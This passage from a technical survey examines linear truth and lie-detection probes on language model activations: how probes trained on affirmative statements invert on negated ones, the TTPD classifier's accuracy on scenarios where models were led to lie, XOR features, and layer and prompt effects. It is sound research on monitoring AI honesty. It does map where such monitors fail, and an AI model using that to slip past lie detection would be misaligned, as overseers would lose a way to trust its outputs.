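Here μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset, with affirmative and negated statements counted as separate datasets. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction is t_G, and the polarity-sensitive direction is t_P.

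The equation reduces to μ + τ(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and to μ + τ(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. True and false statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated.

The polarity-sensitive vector t_P follows the product τ·p, which is the XOR feature of truth and negation written as a plus or minus sign. Despite its name, the vector doesn't mark whether a statement contains "not", because μ already includes the average effect of that word. On the city data, τ·p takes the same values as close association, so the equation can't distinguish a polarity-sensitive kind of truth from plain association there.

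For a single topic, the equation can always be satisfied, because any two directions for affirmative and negated statements are the sum and difference of some pair of vectors. The claim becomes testable when the same t_G and t_P have to fit several topics and then work on new ones. Bürger and colleagues reported a two-dimensional structure of this kind in the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B, in LLaMA2-13B-chat and in Gemma-7B-Instruct, and they called the finding universal because it appeared in all of these models.

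The equation also treats true and false as exact opposites, but a dataset with equal numbers of each can't confirm this, because subtracting the overall average always puts the two groups' averages at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. Testing the symmetry requires a third kind of statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no grounds to accept or reject. It reports a separate signal for these statements and an asymmetry between truth and falsehood. A probe that reads only t_G would still have to label these statements true or false.

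### When a probe trained on affirmative statements inverts

The equation makes it possible to calculate how an affirmative-only probe will do on negated statements. Let g be the length of t_G and q the length of t_P, and suppose the two are perpendicular. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction

w = (μ + t_G + t_P) − (μ − t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)

An affirmative statement lies τ(t_G + t_P) away from its dataset's average, so relative to that average its score is

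2τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2τ(g² + q²)

A negated statement lies τ(t_G − t_P) away from its own average, and its score is

2τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2τ(g² − q²)

The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P and backwards if t_P is longer. (The second result doesn't depend on the right angle, because the two cross terms cancel. Without it, the affirmative score would gain an extra term.)

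In three numerical cases, g² + q² is 5, so the probe does equally well on affirmative statements in all three. The AUROCs are for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| g | q | g² − q² | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | above 0.999 | 0.97 | Success |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | Chance |
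| 1 | 2 | −3 | above 0.999 | 0.03 | Inversion |

In all three cases t_G is present, and a probe that used it alone would classify both polarities well.

The same lengths determine the angle between the two datasets' axes. Its cosine is (g² − q²)/(g² + q²), which is 0.6 in the first case, 0 in the second and −0.6 in the third. When the axes in Marks and Tegmark's plots are perpendicular, a probe performs at chance on negated statements, and when they are opposed, its labels are inverted. Poulis and colleagues measured how the balance between t_G and t_P shifts from layer to layer. Because of this shift, one model can produce all three results.

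Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these quantities in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in all four combinations of truth and polarity. On facts left out of training, the direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements but 0.079 for negated ones, which means it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction, computed from both polarities, reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model's activations did contain information about their truth.

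The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The negative sign is consistent with the inversion. But if noise were equal in all directions, this cosine and the AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements would give an AUROC of about 0.19 on negated ones, a weaker inversion than the one measured. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which could explain the difference.

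Vicidomini also recovered t_P without telling the algorithm which statements were negated. The method takes pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts one activation from the other. It then pools the differences from affirmative and negated pairs and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the direction along which they are largest. According to the equation, the difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for an affirmative pair and 2(t_G − t_P) for a negated pair, so in an even mixture the largest direction should be whichever of t_G and t_P is longer. The recovered direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, so t_P was again longer. All these polarity results come from a single model, though the study covers 14 models on other questions.

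### TTPD: estimating the directions and classifying statements

If the training data contain both polarities, t_G can be estimated directly. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), which is trained in five steps. Their code applies it to layer 12 of Llama3-8B-Instruct.

1. Compute the activations of labelled true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and subtract each dataset's average from its activations.
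2. Find the t_G and t_P that best fit what remains, by minimising the sum of ‖a − μ − τ·t_G − τ·p·t_P‖² over all statements. This is ordinary least squares.
3. Train a logistic regression on the original activations to predict whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Its weights give a third vector, v, which does mark polarity itself.
4. Reduce each activation to two numbers, a·t_G and a·v.
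5. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from these two numbers.

To classify a new statement, TTPD computes the two numbers and applies the second logistic regression. This requires no label for whether the statement contains "not".

Step 2 has a simple solution when all four kinds of statement are equally common. Let d_A be the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let d_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then t_G = (d_A + d_N)/4 and t_P = (d_A − d_N)/4. For example, if d_A is (2, 4) and d_N is (2, −4), then t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). This is the inversion case from the table, and t_G still separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

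TTPD estimates t_P but doesn't use it to classify. In balanced data, including t_P in the fit doesn't change t_G, which points in the same direction as a mass-mean probe trained on the pooled statements. Including it matters when the data are unbalanced. With three affirmative statements for every negated one, the plain difference of means would be 2t_G + t_P, so the probe would include some of the reversing feature.

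If "not" moves all negated statements, true or false, some distance along t_G, then no single cut-off on a·t_G suits both polarities. The polarity score a·v lets the classifier correct for such a shift. The result is still a linear probe, because both scores are linear in the activation. But its last step fits only two weights and a constant, whereas an ordinary logistic regression on this model fits 4,096 weights.

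TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. A harder test used 52 realistic scenarios by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which preliminary context leads the model to lie or to answer honestly. In *Truth is Universal*, Llama3-8B-Instruct generated the replies, and the paper's first author sorted them by hand into lies and honest answers. The classifiers had trained only on simple labelled statements.

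| Method | Accuracy on real-world lies |
|---|---|
| TTPD | 95 ± 2% |
| Logistic regression | 79 ± 8% |
| CCS | 73 ± 12% |

These figures come from an early summary of the work. The published abstract gives 94% for real-world lies as well, and the conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5%.

The lead over the other two methods is large, but 52 scenarios are not many. If each counts once, 95% accuracy means two or three errors, 79% means about eleven, and 73% means about fourteen. In addition, only one person decided which replies were lies.

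The comparison is stronger evidence that TTPD works as a lie detector than that the explanation of why negation causes trouble is right. Logistic regression could have done worse because it fits thousands of weights to a narrow set of sentences, even if none of its errors involved polarity. To isolate the effect of the two directions, one would compare TTPD with an equally restricted probe that ignores polarity, and count errors separately for affirmative and negated replies.

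### Is the general truth direction a single feature?

A direction that works for both polarities may still depend on something else that is constant in the training data. A reader of the paper asked online whether t_G is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of several, such as XOR(is_true, is_french) or AND(is_true, is_end_of_sentence). The XOR feature matches truth for English statements and is reversed for French ones.

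One of the paper's authors agreed that they "cannot rule out" such a combination, because no one can test every possible change in the data. In t_G's favour, the author pointed out that although the training statements covered few topics and all ended in a full stop, the direction worked reasonably well on new topics, on new types of statement, on the real-world lies and at other final tokens, such as an exclamation mark. The author thought many more tests would be needed to be highly confident that t_G is elementary, "if something like that even exists".

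The concession matters because the g² − q² calculation also applies to t_G itself. Suppose t_G is h + f, where h separates true from false in any language and f reverses in French. An English statement then lies τ(h + f) from the average and a French one τ(h − f). A probe along t_G scores French statements in proportion to ‖h‖² − ‖f‖², so it could pass every English test of negation and still invert in French if f is longer than h. The reader's second example, a feature that exists only at the end of a sentence, is less dangerous because its absence elsewhere weakens the probe's signal but can't reverse it.

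Good results on new data make a large f less likely for the changes that Bürger and colleagues tried, but they provide little evidence about changes nobody has tried. TTPD itself does not guard against a large f, because it separates out only the one reversing feature for which it has labels.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. If so, a t_G estimated from a handful of topics will probably combine the general direction with some narrower ones that those topics happen to share.

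Vicidomini's results for affirmative statements suggest the same thing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single axis computed from pairs of facts in CounterFact, a large collection of factual statements, had an AUROC of 0.792. A logistic regression on the whole activation reached 0.854. When Vicidomini mixed in questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the axis fell to 0.638, while the logistic regression fell only to 0.841. The mixture was therefore not much harder to classify, but one direction no longer worked for all of it.

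Vicidomini then computed a separate axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, in 14 models with fewer than four billion parameters. The axes pointed in different directions, but the pattern of angles between them was similar from model to model. The correlation was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after a correction for measurement error. In an early layer, the correlations were close to zero, so the pattern is unlikely to reflect only similar wording. Vicidomini concluded that the overall truth axis is a mixture.

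One kind of fact can dominate such a mixture. In an earlier version of the analysis, which pooled eight kinds of fact, the shared axis had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for one of them, the continent a place belongs to. That axis pointed against the axes for facts about languages, so the shared axis would have tended to give reversed results for those facts. The SVD is especially prone to this because the pairs with the largest differences dominate it. A least-squares average such as t_G is less affected, though a topic with unusually large differences still pulls it. These measurements also used sentences without a final full stop, so part of the difference within each pair came from the last word itself.

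Vicidomini suggests that how well a single direction works may also depend on how much the model knows. Vicidomini estimates this knowledge by the share of 200 factual prompts that a model completes correctly, and states that within each model family, models that know more lose less by relying on a single direction. The figures don't consistently support this. Of the two Gemma models, the one that completed 36% of the prompts correctly lost 0.098 in AUROC, while the one that completed 34% lost only 0.007. The two Granite models also go against the pattern, but only slightly.

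These results don't settle whether t_G is a mixture. The 33 axes come from affirmative statements alone, so each should combine a general part (t_G) with a part that reverses under negation (t_P), and the topics could differ in either. A more direct test would estimate t_G and t_P separately for each topic and compare the t_G vectors. It would also need larger models, since Marks and Tegmark found that axes that were opposed in LLaMA-2-13B became aligned in LLaMA-2-70B.

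## Can a feature that never varies in training spoil a probe?

Polarity never varies in a training set of affirmative statements, yet it can reverse a probe's results on negated ones. In January 2024, Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that any other constant feature could do the same, such as the topic, the language or the speaker. A constant feature can't itself help a probe tell true statements from false ones, but Marks worried about its XOR with truth, a feature that is on when exactly one of the two is on.

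Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on statements that begin with "Bob:" and then uses it on statements that begin with "Alice:".

| Used for | Statement | True? | "Alice:"? | True XOR "Alice:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training | Bob: The city of Kaifeng is in Mexico. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | 1 | 1 | 0 |
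| Test | Alice: The city of Tijuana is in the United Arab Emirates. | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Truth and the XOR are identical in the training rows, so the probe will use both if the activations contain both. In the test rows, the XOR is the opposite of truth, so if the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe performs at chance. This is the same g² − q² result as before, with "Alice:" in place of "not".

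### Does a model that represents two features also represent their XOR?

A feature that never varies in training doesn't have to spoil a probe. Marks counts a feature as linearly represented if a linear probe can read it accurately, whether or not the model uses it. Suppose a model represents features a and b along two perpendicular axes, each as a 0 or a 1, so that the four combinations form the corners of a square. The line a + b = 1.5 separates the corner where both are 1 from the other three, so a probe can read "a and b". The line a + b = 0.5 does the same for "a or b". But, as with association and "not", no line can separate the two corners where XOR is true from the two where it is false. To make XOR readable, the model needs a third direction and a nonlinear step to compute the value along it.

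Once the model has that third direction, the four combinations become the corners of a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any group of corners from the rest, so a linear probe can read every logical function of a and b. Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper about CCS, suggested this as a reason for models to represent XORs. Shah was discussing the features in that paper and only guessed that the pattern was common. Marks found the idea "absolutely bonkers", ran experiments to disprove it, and concluded that Shah was right. Marks also stated a stronger version, in which models represent the XOR of any two features they represent.

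That version of the claim can't hold for XORs of arbitrarily many features. If it also applied to the XORs themselves, N features would produce 2^N − 1 features in total. A theorem by Forster implies that, if the N original features can occur in every combination, making all of these linearly readable takes at least 2^(N/2) − 1 dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for at most 24 original features. A realistic version of the claim has to be limited to XORs of a few features.

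### The Alice and Bob experiment

Marks used the cities and neg_cities datasets, putting "Alice:" before half of the statements and "Bob:" before the rest. Each statement had the same prefix as its negation. The probes used layer 14 activations from LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop. Marks tested them on a random 20% of the statements.

The most telling target was "Alice:" XOR "not", which is true for Alice's affirmative statements and Bob's negated ones. Marks chose it because it had no obvious use in the model. Probes classified it almost perfectly. They also succeeded on every other XOR that Marks tried, including one that combined two word choices, "true" or "false" and "banana" or "shed", appended to random text.

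The random split could put a statement in the training set and its negation in the test set, but this can't have inflated the result. The two share a prefix and have opposite truth values, so they have opposite values of the XOR. A probe that had memorised the label for the city would have got the negation wrong.

Marks then centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, subtracting each group's average activation. A linear probe could no longer detect whether a statement contained "not", but it could still predict the XOR. If "Alice:" changed the activations in the same way for both groups, the probe would be at chance on the XOR. The effect of the speaker's name must therefore depend on whether the statement is negated.

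As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not" in the shuffled network, because each word still entered it as the same vector every time. But they didn't exceed 75% accuracy on the XOR. A probe can reach 75% by computing "Alice:" OR "not", which differs from the XOR only in the quarter of statements that contain both. Detecting the XOR more accurately therefore seems to depend on what the model has learned.

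Others had less success finding XORs. One researcher put the same names before Amazon reviews and looked for the XOR of name and sentiment in an unnamed internal model. Probes were over 90% accurate on each feature but at most 75% accurate on the XOR. Another group, using the much smaller Pythia-70M, exceeded 75% on the XOR only at the last layer and at one point in training. These checks were quick and informal, but they are evidence against the claim that models represent the XOR of every pair of features.

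Marks also found that truth probes trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, while those trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones. If every XOR were as strong as the features it combines, both kinds of probe should have done no better than chance on the new statements. Marks admitted to being confused, because there was good evidence that probes can read XORs, an argument that this should stop linear probes from generalising, and good evidence that they often generalise anyway.

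### Why the speaker matters less than "not"

Probes might avoid this problem if XORs are usually weaker than basic features, meaning that activations vary less along their directions. Marks saw signs of this in a principal component analysis of the same data. The presence of "not" appeared along the first component and "Alice:" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

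A weak XOR does little damage to a probe. If the XOR direction for truth and "Alice:" is half as long as the truth direction, a mass-mean probe trained on Bob's statements still ranks Alice's statements correctly, though the gap between the average scores of true and false statements shrinks to 60% of its size in training. Shah pointed out more generally that the probe would be less confident but could still be right every time.

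Weak XORs can add up, though. Suppose sixteen features are constant in training, and the XOR of each with truth is a quarter as long as the truth direction. If only one of the sixteen changes, the probe is barely affected. If all sixteen change, their XORs together exactly cancel the contribution of truth (16 × (1/4)² = 1). This would fit Marks's observation that probes tend to get steadily worse as the test data become less like the training data.

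*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* (2026), a project run partly by an automated research system from Redwood Research, supports the premise that strength decides which feature a probe follows. It compared 37 text features in pairs. For example, a probe trained to separate Spanish code from English prose was then given Spanish prose and English code to classify. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B generally followed the feature that changed the average activation more. A single strength score for each feature was enough to predict which one the probe would follow in 96.5% of the pairs held out from fitting the scores. The human author suspects that at least one of the project's conclusions is wrong but is about 80% confident in the overall story. The project didn't test XORs, but it found that lying was among the weakest features, and an XOR can more easily outweigh a weak target.

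Negation is an exception to the rule that XORs are weak. In Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the XOR of truth and polarity was stronger than truth itself, probably because this XOR is also a basic feature. For statements about cities, it matches whether the city and country are associated, which helps a model predict text whether or not the sentence is negated. The model may well compute association first and derive the truth of a negated statement from it. The XOR of truth and "Alice:" has no comparable use, which would explain why changing the speaker did so little harm.

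### Accident or use?

Why would a model represent "Alice:" XOR "not" at all? Shah thought that some XORs are useful and others are accidents.

In the simplest version of the accident explanation, a large network scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that some direction will match almost any function of them. The shuffled model is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out. One reader simulated small random networks and found that XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained language models often store information redundantly, and shuffling may destroy that redundancy.

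Another reader suggested interference. If the model uses some of the same components to process "Alice:" and "not", it will process each slightly differently when the other is present. A consistent difference is enough for a probe to read the XOR. This fits the centring experiment well, since the effect of the name depended on polarity.

Marks leaned towards a third explanation, in which a probe assembles the XOR from features that the model computes for other reasons. For example, a model that represents "first name is Michael" and "last name is Jordan" probably also has a feature for Michael Jordan, which is on when both are. Subtracting twice that feature from the sum of the other two gives their XOR. For an arbitrary pair such as "Alice:" and "not", the probe would have to combine many features, each loosely related to the pair. Marks thought near-perfect accuracy from such a combination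 would be surprising, but still considered this the best explanation.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) showed how training a toy network to compute one logical function can make others readable. The network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and learned to compute the AND of every pair. It connected every input to every neuron, so that different groups of neurons responded differently to each combination of two inputs. A different weighted sum of the same neurons gives the XOR, although the network was never trained to compute it.

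The weights are larger for the XOR than for a single input (in Newgas's worked example, the largest total weight on any group of neurons is 40/3 for the XOR and 4 for a single input). Probe training usually penalises large weights, so the probe should favour the basic feature. That would explain both of Marks's findings, that XORs are readable and that probes generalise anyway. But the network is tiny and doesn't process language, and Newgas notes that one common penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, can sometimes reverse the preference. The toy network also worked with a random first layer, which is another reason not to conclude too much from the shuffled LLaMA.

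Shah argued that an XOR with "not" could be useful because it may be exactly what a model needs to work out the effect of the "not". *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct. The models read an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and had to answer whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. When both sentences describe the same event, the answer depends on whether their polarities agree, which is an XOR.

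Doan and colleagues searched for a part of the activation that carried this relation. They replaced that part with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as the XOR predicted. To check that the part didn't just carry the polarity of one sentence, they included prompts that flipped both polarities, which should leave the answer unchanged. The replacements had the predicted effect, so this XOR affects the models' answers as well as being available to a probe.

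How well the relation carried over between prompts, however, depended on whether the two sentences described the same event. This suggests the models compute the relation when the task requires it, rather than computing the XOR of any two polarities. This result therefore supports Shah's explanation for negation but does not explain "Alice:" XOR "not".

### Is this a new problem?

Shah saw the problem as ordinary spurious correlation. If b is always off in training, then a and a XOR b are perfectly correlated, and learning the wrong one is a familiar failure. Shah compared this to the behavior of an agent trained in a game that nearly always contained monsters. The agent learned to collect shields and kept collecting them when there were no monsters.

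Marks replied that the shield example involves two basic features, since collecting shields was correlated with high scores in training. Marks predicted that if shields had been useless in training, the agent would not have learned to collect them, even with monsters always present. An XOR, by contrast, can mislead a probe even when no basic features are correlated.

Marks could stop the word "China" from predicting truth by carefully choosing the countries in the dataset's false statements. Nobody can do the same for every logical function of every unwanted feature, a task Marks called "totally unmanageable". Shah agreed that careful data couldn't solve this but expected most of these XORs to be too weak to matter. Marks granted that linear probes would look more trustworthy if XORs turned out not to affect generalisation in practice. They therefore disagree about how strong XORs are compared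 with the features people want to detect, which no one has yet measured across a wide range of features.

A negation test checks only one of the many features that are constant in training, so a probe that passes may still fail when the language, topic or speaker changes. Testing every combination of changes is impossible, because even 20 such features have more than a million. The best features to test are those that will vary where people use the probe and that strongly affect the activations. A probe that fails the negation test won't necessarily fail when something else changes, because negation probably has an unusually strong XOR with truth.

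A probe can pass by only a narrow margin, which the tester can measure with labelled statements for both values of the feature. If English and French replace affirmative and negated, for example, t_G is the part of the truth signal that both languages share and t_P is the part that reverses between them. If t_P is 80% as long as t_G, a mass-mean probe trained on English will still rank French statements correctly on average, but with only 22% of the separation it has in English.

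## Does the failure depend on the layer, the model or the prompt?

The failure depends on all three. A probe trained on affirmative statements can invert at one layer of a model and pass a few layers later. It can also pass in one model and fail at a similar depth in another of the same size. Adding a question to the statement also changes the direction a probe learns. Bao and colleagues compared models, reading one layer in each, while Poulis and colleagues compared layers and prompts.

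### Eight Llama models, one layer each

In Bao and colleagues' negation experiment, the four probes were a small neural network, logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. The six topics were animal classes, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors' home countries and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues counted a topic as passed if the AUROC on negated statements, averaged over three runs, was above 0.5.

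| Model | Layers in the model | Layer read (base / assistant version) | Topics passed (base / assistant version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 12 / 13 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 13 / 13 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 / 13 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 33 / 33 | 5 / 6 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. Capability fits their results better than size does. Llama-3.1-8B matched the larger but older Llama-2-13B. The probes also passed on four topics in Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-2-7B, with a borderline result on scientific facts.

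Their claim that the model matters more than the probe is based on how closely all four probes agree from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards. But all four were trained on the same affirmative statements, so the probes differed only in the type of classifier.

The comparison would have been more revealing with TTPD, the classifier by Bürger and colleagues that learns from both affirmative and negated statements. Bao and colleagues left it out because they expected it to have no advantage in capable models, and because its outputs on Llama-3.1-8B resembled those of the mass-mean probe. Testing it could have been informative on Llama-2-7B, where success on new facts would have shown that the model had a consistent truth direction that the other probes missed.

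The pass mark of 0.5 is lenient. In the two-direction account, a mass-mean probe exceeds it on negated statements when the general truth direction t_G is longer than the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. The number of passes is therefore roughly the number of topics on which t_G was longer than t_P at the probed layer.

On this interpretation, the result for Llama-2-7B is the clearest, because t_P was longer on all six topics. If each topic were a coin toss, a model would fail all six only one time in 64. Four or more passes would occur about one time in three, so the results for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with the two directions being about equally long.

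### Did the choice of layer decide the result?

Other measurements suggest that the directions were about equally long at those layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axes for affirmative and negated city statements were perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned at later layers. Bao and colleagues probed layer 13 of that model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P were about equally strong at layer 12. Bao and colleagues probed layer 13 of this model and layer 12 of its base version. The same probes might have passed on more topics a few layers later.

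Bao and colleagues chose each layer by dividing the variance between the averages of true and false statements by the variance within each group. A high ratio means the two groups are easy to separate, but it doesn't show whether they separate in the same direction for both polarities. In the two-direction account, if t_G and t_P are perpendicular with lengths g and q, the variance between the groups is g² + q² for both polarities. A layer where t_P is longer can therefore have as high a ratio as one where t_G is longer.

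This method gave little guidance for Llama-2-7B. The ratio peaked clearly only for the Spanish translations, and true and false statements on the other topics were poorly separated at every layer. Bao and colleagues took this as a sign that the model represents truth separately in each domain. It may also be that t_G overtakes t_P in this model too, but after layer 13. Testing the probes at every layer would distinguish these explanations.

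The choice of layer can't explain all the variation between models. Bao and colleagues read all eight models at roughly the same relative depth, between 35% and 44% of the way through, yet t_P was longer on every topic in Llama-2-7B and t_G was longer on nearly every topic in Llama-3.1-70B. The models may differ in how early t_G becomes longer than t_P rather than in whether it does.

### One model at every layer

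Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at each layer of four assistant models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. They used Marks and Tegmark's city statements, with 1,116 affirmative statements for training and 478 for testing, and read the activation at the final token.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements by layer 8, but it was inverted on negated statements from layer 4 to layer 10. A researcher with only affirmative statements would have had no reason to prefer layer 20 to layer 8.

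Poulis and colleagues also measured the shares of truth-related variance in the activations that lie along t_G and t_P. In the two-direction account, these shares should be proportional to g² and q², so the earlier formula for the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions, (g² − q²)/(g² + q²), predicts the probe's behavior.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Implied cosine | Predicted result on negated statements | Measured result |
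|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.09 | −0.62 | Inversion | Inversion |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | Chance | Between inversion and good transfer |
| 16 | Falling | Larger than t_P's | Positive | Success | Good transfer |

The prediction for layer 7 is close in size as well as in sign. With equal noise in all directions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements would have one of about 0.03 on negated statements. (The formula is for a mass-mean probe, so it should match logistic regression only roughly.)

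If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, their shares of the truth-related variance add up to 0.47 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12. The rest lies along other directions, perhaps ones that work for only some topics.

Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional structure Bürger and colleagues reported at layer 12 belongs to a transitional stage and isn't a universal property of truth directions. This is a fair objection to calling the structure universal, but the equation still holds. It allows t_G and t_P to have any lengths, and t_P becomes short at later layers. A method such as TTPD is less valuable where t_P is short, because an ordinary probe trained on affirmative statements already points close to t_G.

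The direction also becomes more stable with depth. For city statements, probes from different early layers pointed in different directions, while probes from late layers pointed in similar ones. The change happened sharply in the middle of the model. For arithmetic statements, such as "37 + 15 = 52", probes became accurate at much later layers than for city statements, so no single layer is best for every kind of statement. The variance ratio also peaked at different layers for different tasks.

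### Asking the model whether the statement is correct

In the experiments above, the model received only the statement. Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments with the prompt "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. They also tried three other wordings, such as asking whether the statement was true or false.

Adding the question changed the truth direction. Probes trained with and without it had low cosine similarity, while probes trained with differently worded questions had similar directions. But a probe trained on bare city statements, affirmative or negated, still worked in most layers when the question was present. This is possible because two directions with low cosine similarity can both separate true from false statements, as long as the difference between the groups has a component along each. For arithmetic, probes trained on bare statements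 lost much more accuracy when the question was present.

For negation, the prompt made little difference in the later layers. From about 60% of the way through each of the four models, probes trained on affirmative city statements did well on negated ones with every prompt, and also with no prompt.

Asking the model about correctness helped more with transfer between subjects. In the Llama models, probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on city statements, including negated ones, when the prompt included this question, and poorly otherwise. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on statements that require counting.

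In control tests, when Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the truth directions stayed close to those for bare statements. In other controls, they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or the meaningless "Green table running bright". The directions changed, though less than with the real question, and transfer between subjects didn't improve. Better transfer therefore seems to require both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it.

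One explanation is that the probe reads the answer the model is about to give. After "Answer:", the model has to prepare a word such as "yes" or "no", and this word depends on correctness in the same way for sums and for cities. Such a probe would transfer well between subjects, but it would also repeat the model's mistakes and be of little use for catching a model that is about to lie.

Laubrock's results fit this explanation. The prompt asked whether each statement was true or false, and the probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the model. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, probes trained only on affirmative statements tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. Probes trained the same way on the fine-tuned versions had AUROCs on negated statements of about 0.69 for OLMo 2 and 0.98 for Apertus 1.5. The fine-tuned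 models also answered more accurately than the base models when asked about negated statements.

These inversions occurred with a question in the prompt and well past the depth at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had recovered, so reading a late layer does not rule out inversion. Poulis and colleagues tested only assistant models, so they could not have seen a problem that fine-tuning removes. Bao and colleagues found that the base and assistant versions differed by at most one topic, but they used bare statements and read earlier layers.

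Laubrock also copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model to find where the improvement in the answers came from. By the middle layers, it came from the tokens after the statement. In lower layers, the statement's tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models. Fine-tuning thus seems to have changed mainly how the model uses the statement when it processes the rest of the prompt. In the base models, a probe at the statement's full stop might have done better than one at the end of the prompt.

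### A poor probe, or a truth not yet computed?

An inversion in an early layer has two possible explanations. The model may already have computed whether the negated statement is true, while the probe follows a stronger feature such as word association. Better training data would then fix the probe at the same layer. Or the model may have retrieved the association but not yet applied the "not", in which case no training data would help and the probe would have to read a later layer.

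Poulis and colleagues favor the second explanation for early layers because t_P dominates there. This evidence isn't enough, since a short t_G can still be usable. At layer 7, the share along t_G was small but not zero (0.09).

A t_G above zero also doesn't prove that the model has computed truth. Suppose the activations contain only association, and "not" halves that signal. Along the association direction, the average for true statements minus the average for false ones might be 4 for affirmative statements and −2 for negated ones. The formulas then give t_G = (4 − 2)/4 = 0.5 and t_P = (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5. This t_G points along the association direction, so a probe that used it would invert on negated statements like any other association probe.

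One can tell the explanations apart by fitting t_G on both polarities and measuring its AUROC on new facts, separately for affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini ran nearly this test at layer 14 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.079 on negated statements and t_G reached 0.954. The information was therefore available at that layer, but the affirmative-only probe did not capture it.

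Vicidomini chose layer 14 using only affirmative statements, which shows that this method can select a layer with a severe inversion. Layer 14 is halfway through the model, but at the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G had already overtaken t_P, so the change doesn't happen at a fixed fraction of a model's depth.

There is some evidence that earlier layers haven't finished processing a "not". *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced the effect of negation in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, mainly to attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in layers 4 to 6. Disabling the most important heads made the model less sensitive to negation in templated sentences but slightly improved its handling of negation in more natural ones, so these heads aren't a general negation mechanism. The experiment also measured next-word predictions rather than truth,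 and it covered only one model, far smaller than any of the Llamas.

Both explanations may be right at different depths. A model could first represent only the association, then add a weaker truth signal, and finally represent truth more strongly than association. A probe trained on affirmative statements would invert on negated ones during the first two stages, so its score alone couldn't show which of the two a layer was in. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of t_G rises between layers 7 and 12, which is consistent with this sequence, but the shares don't show when t_G first becomes accurate for both polarities.

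### Newer and larger models

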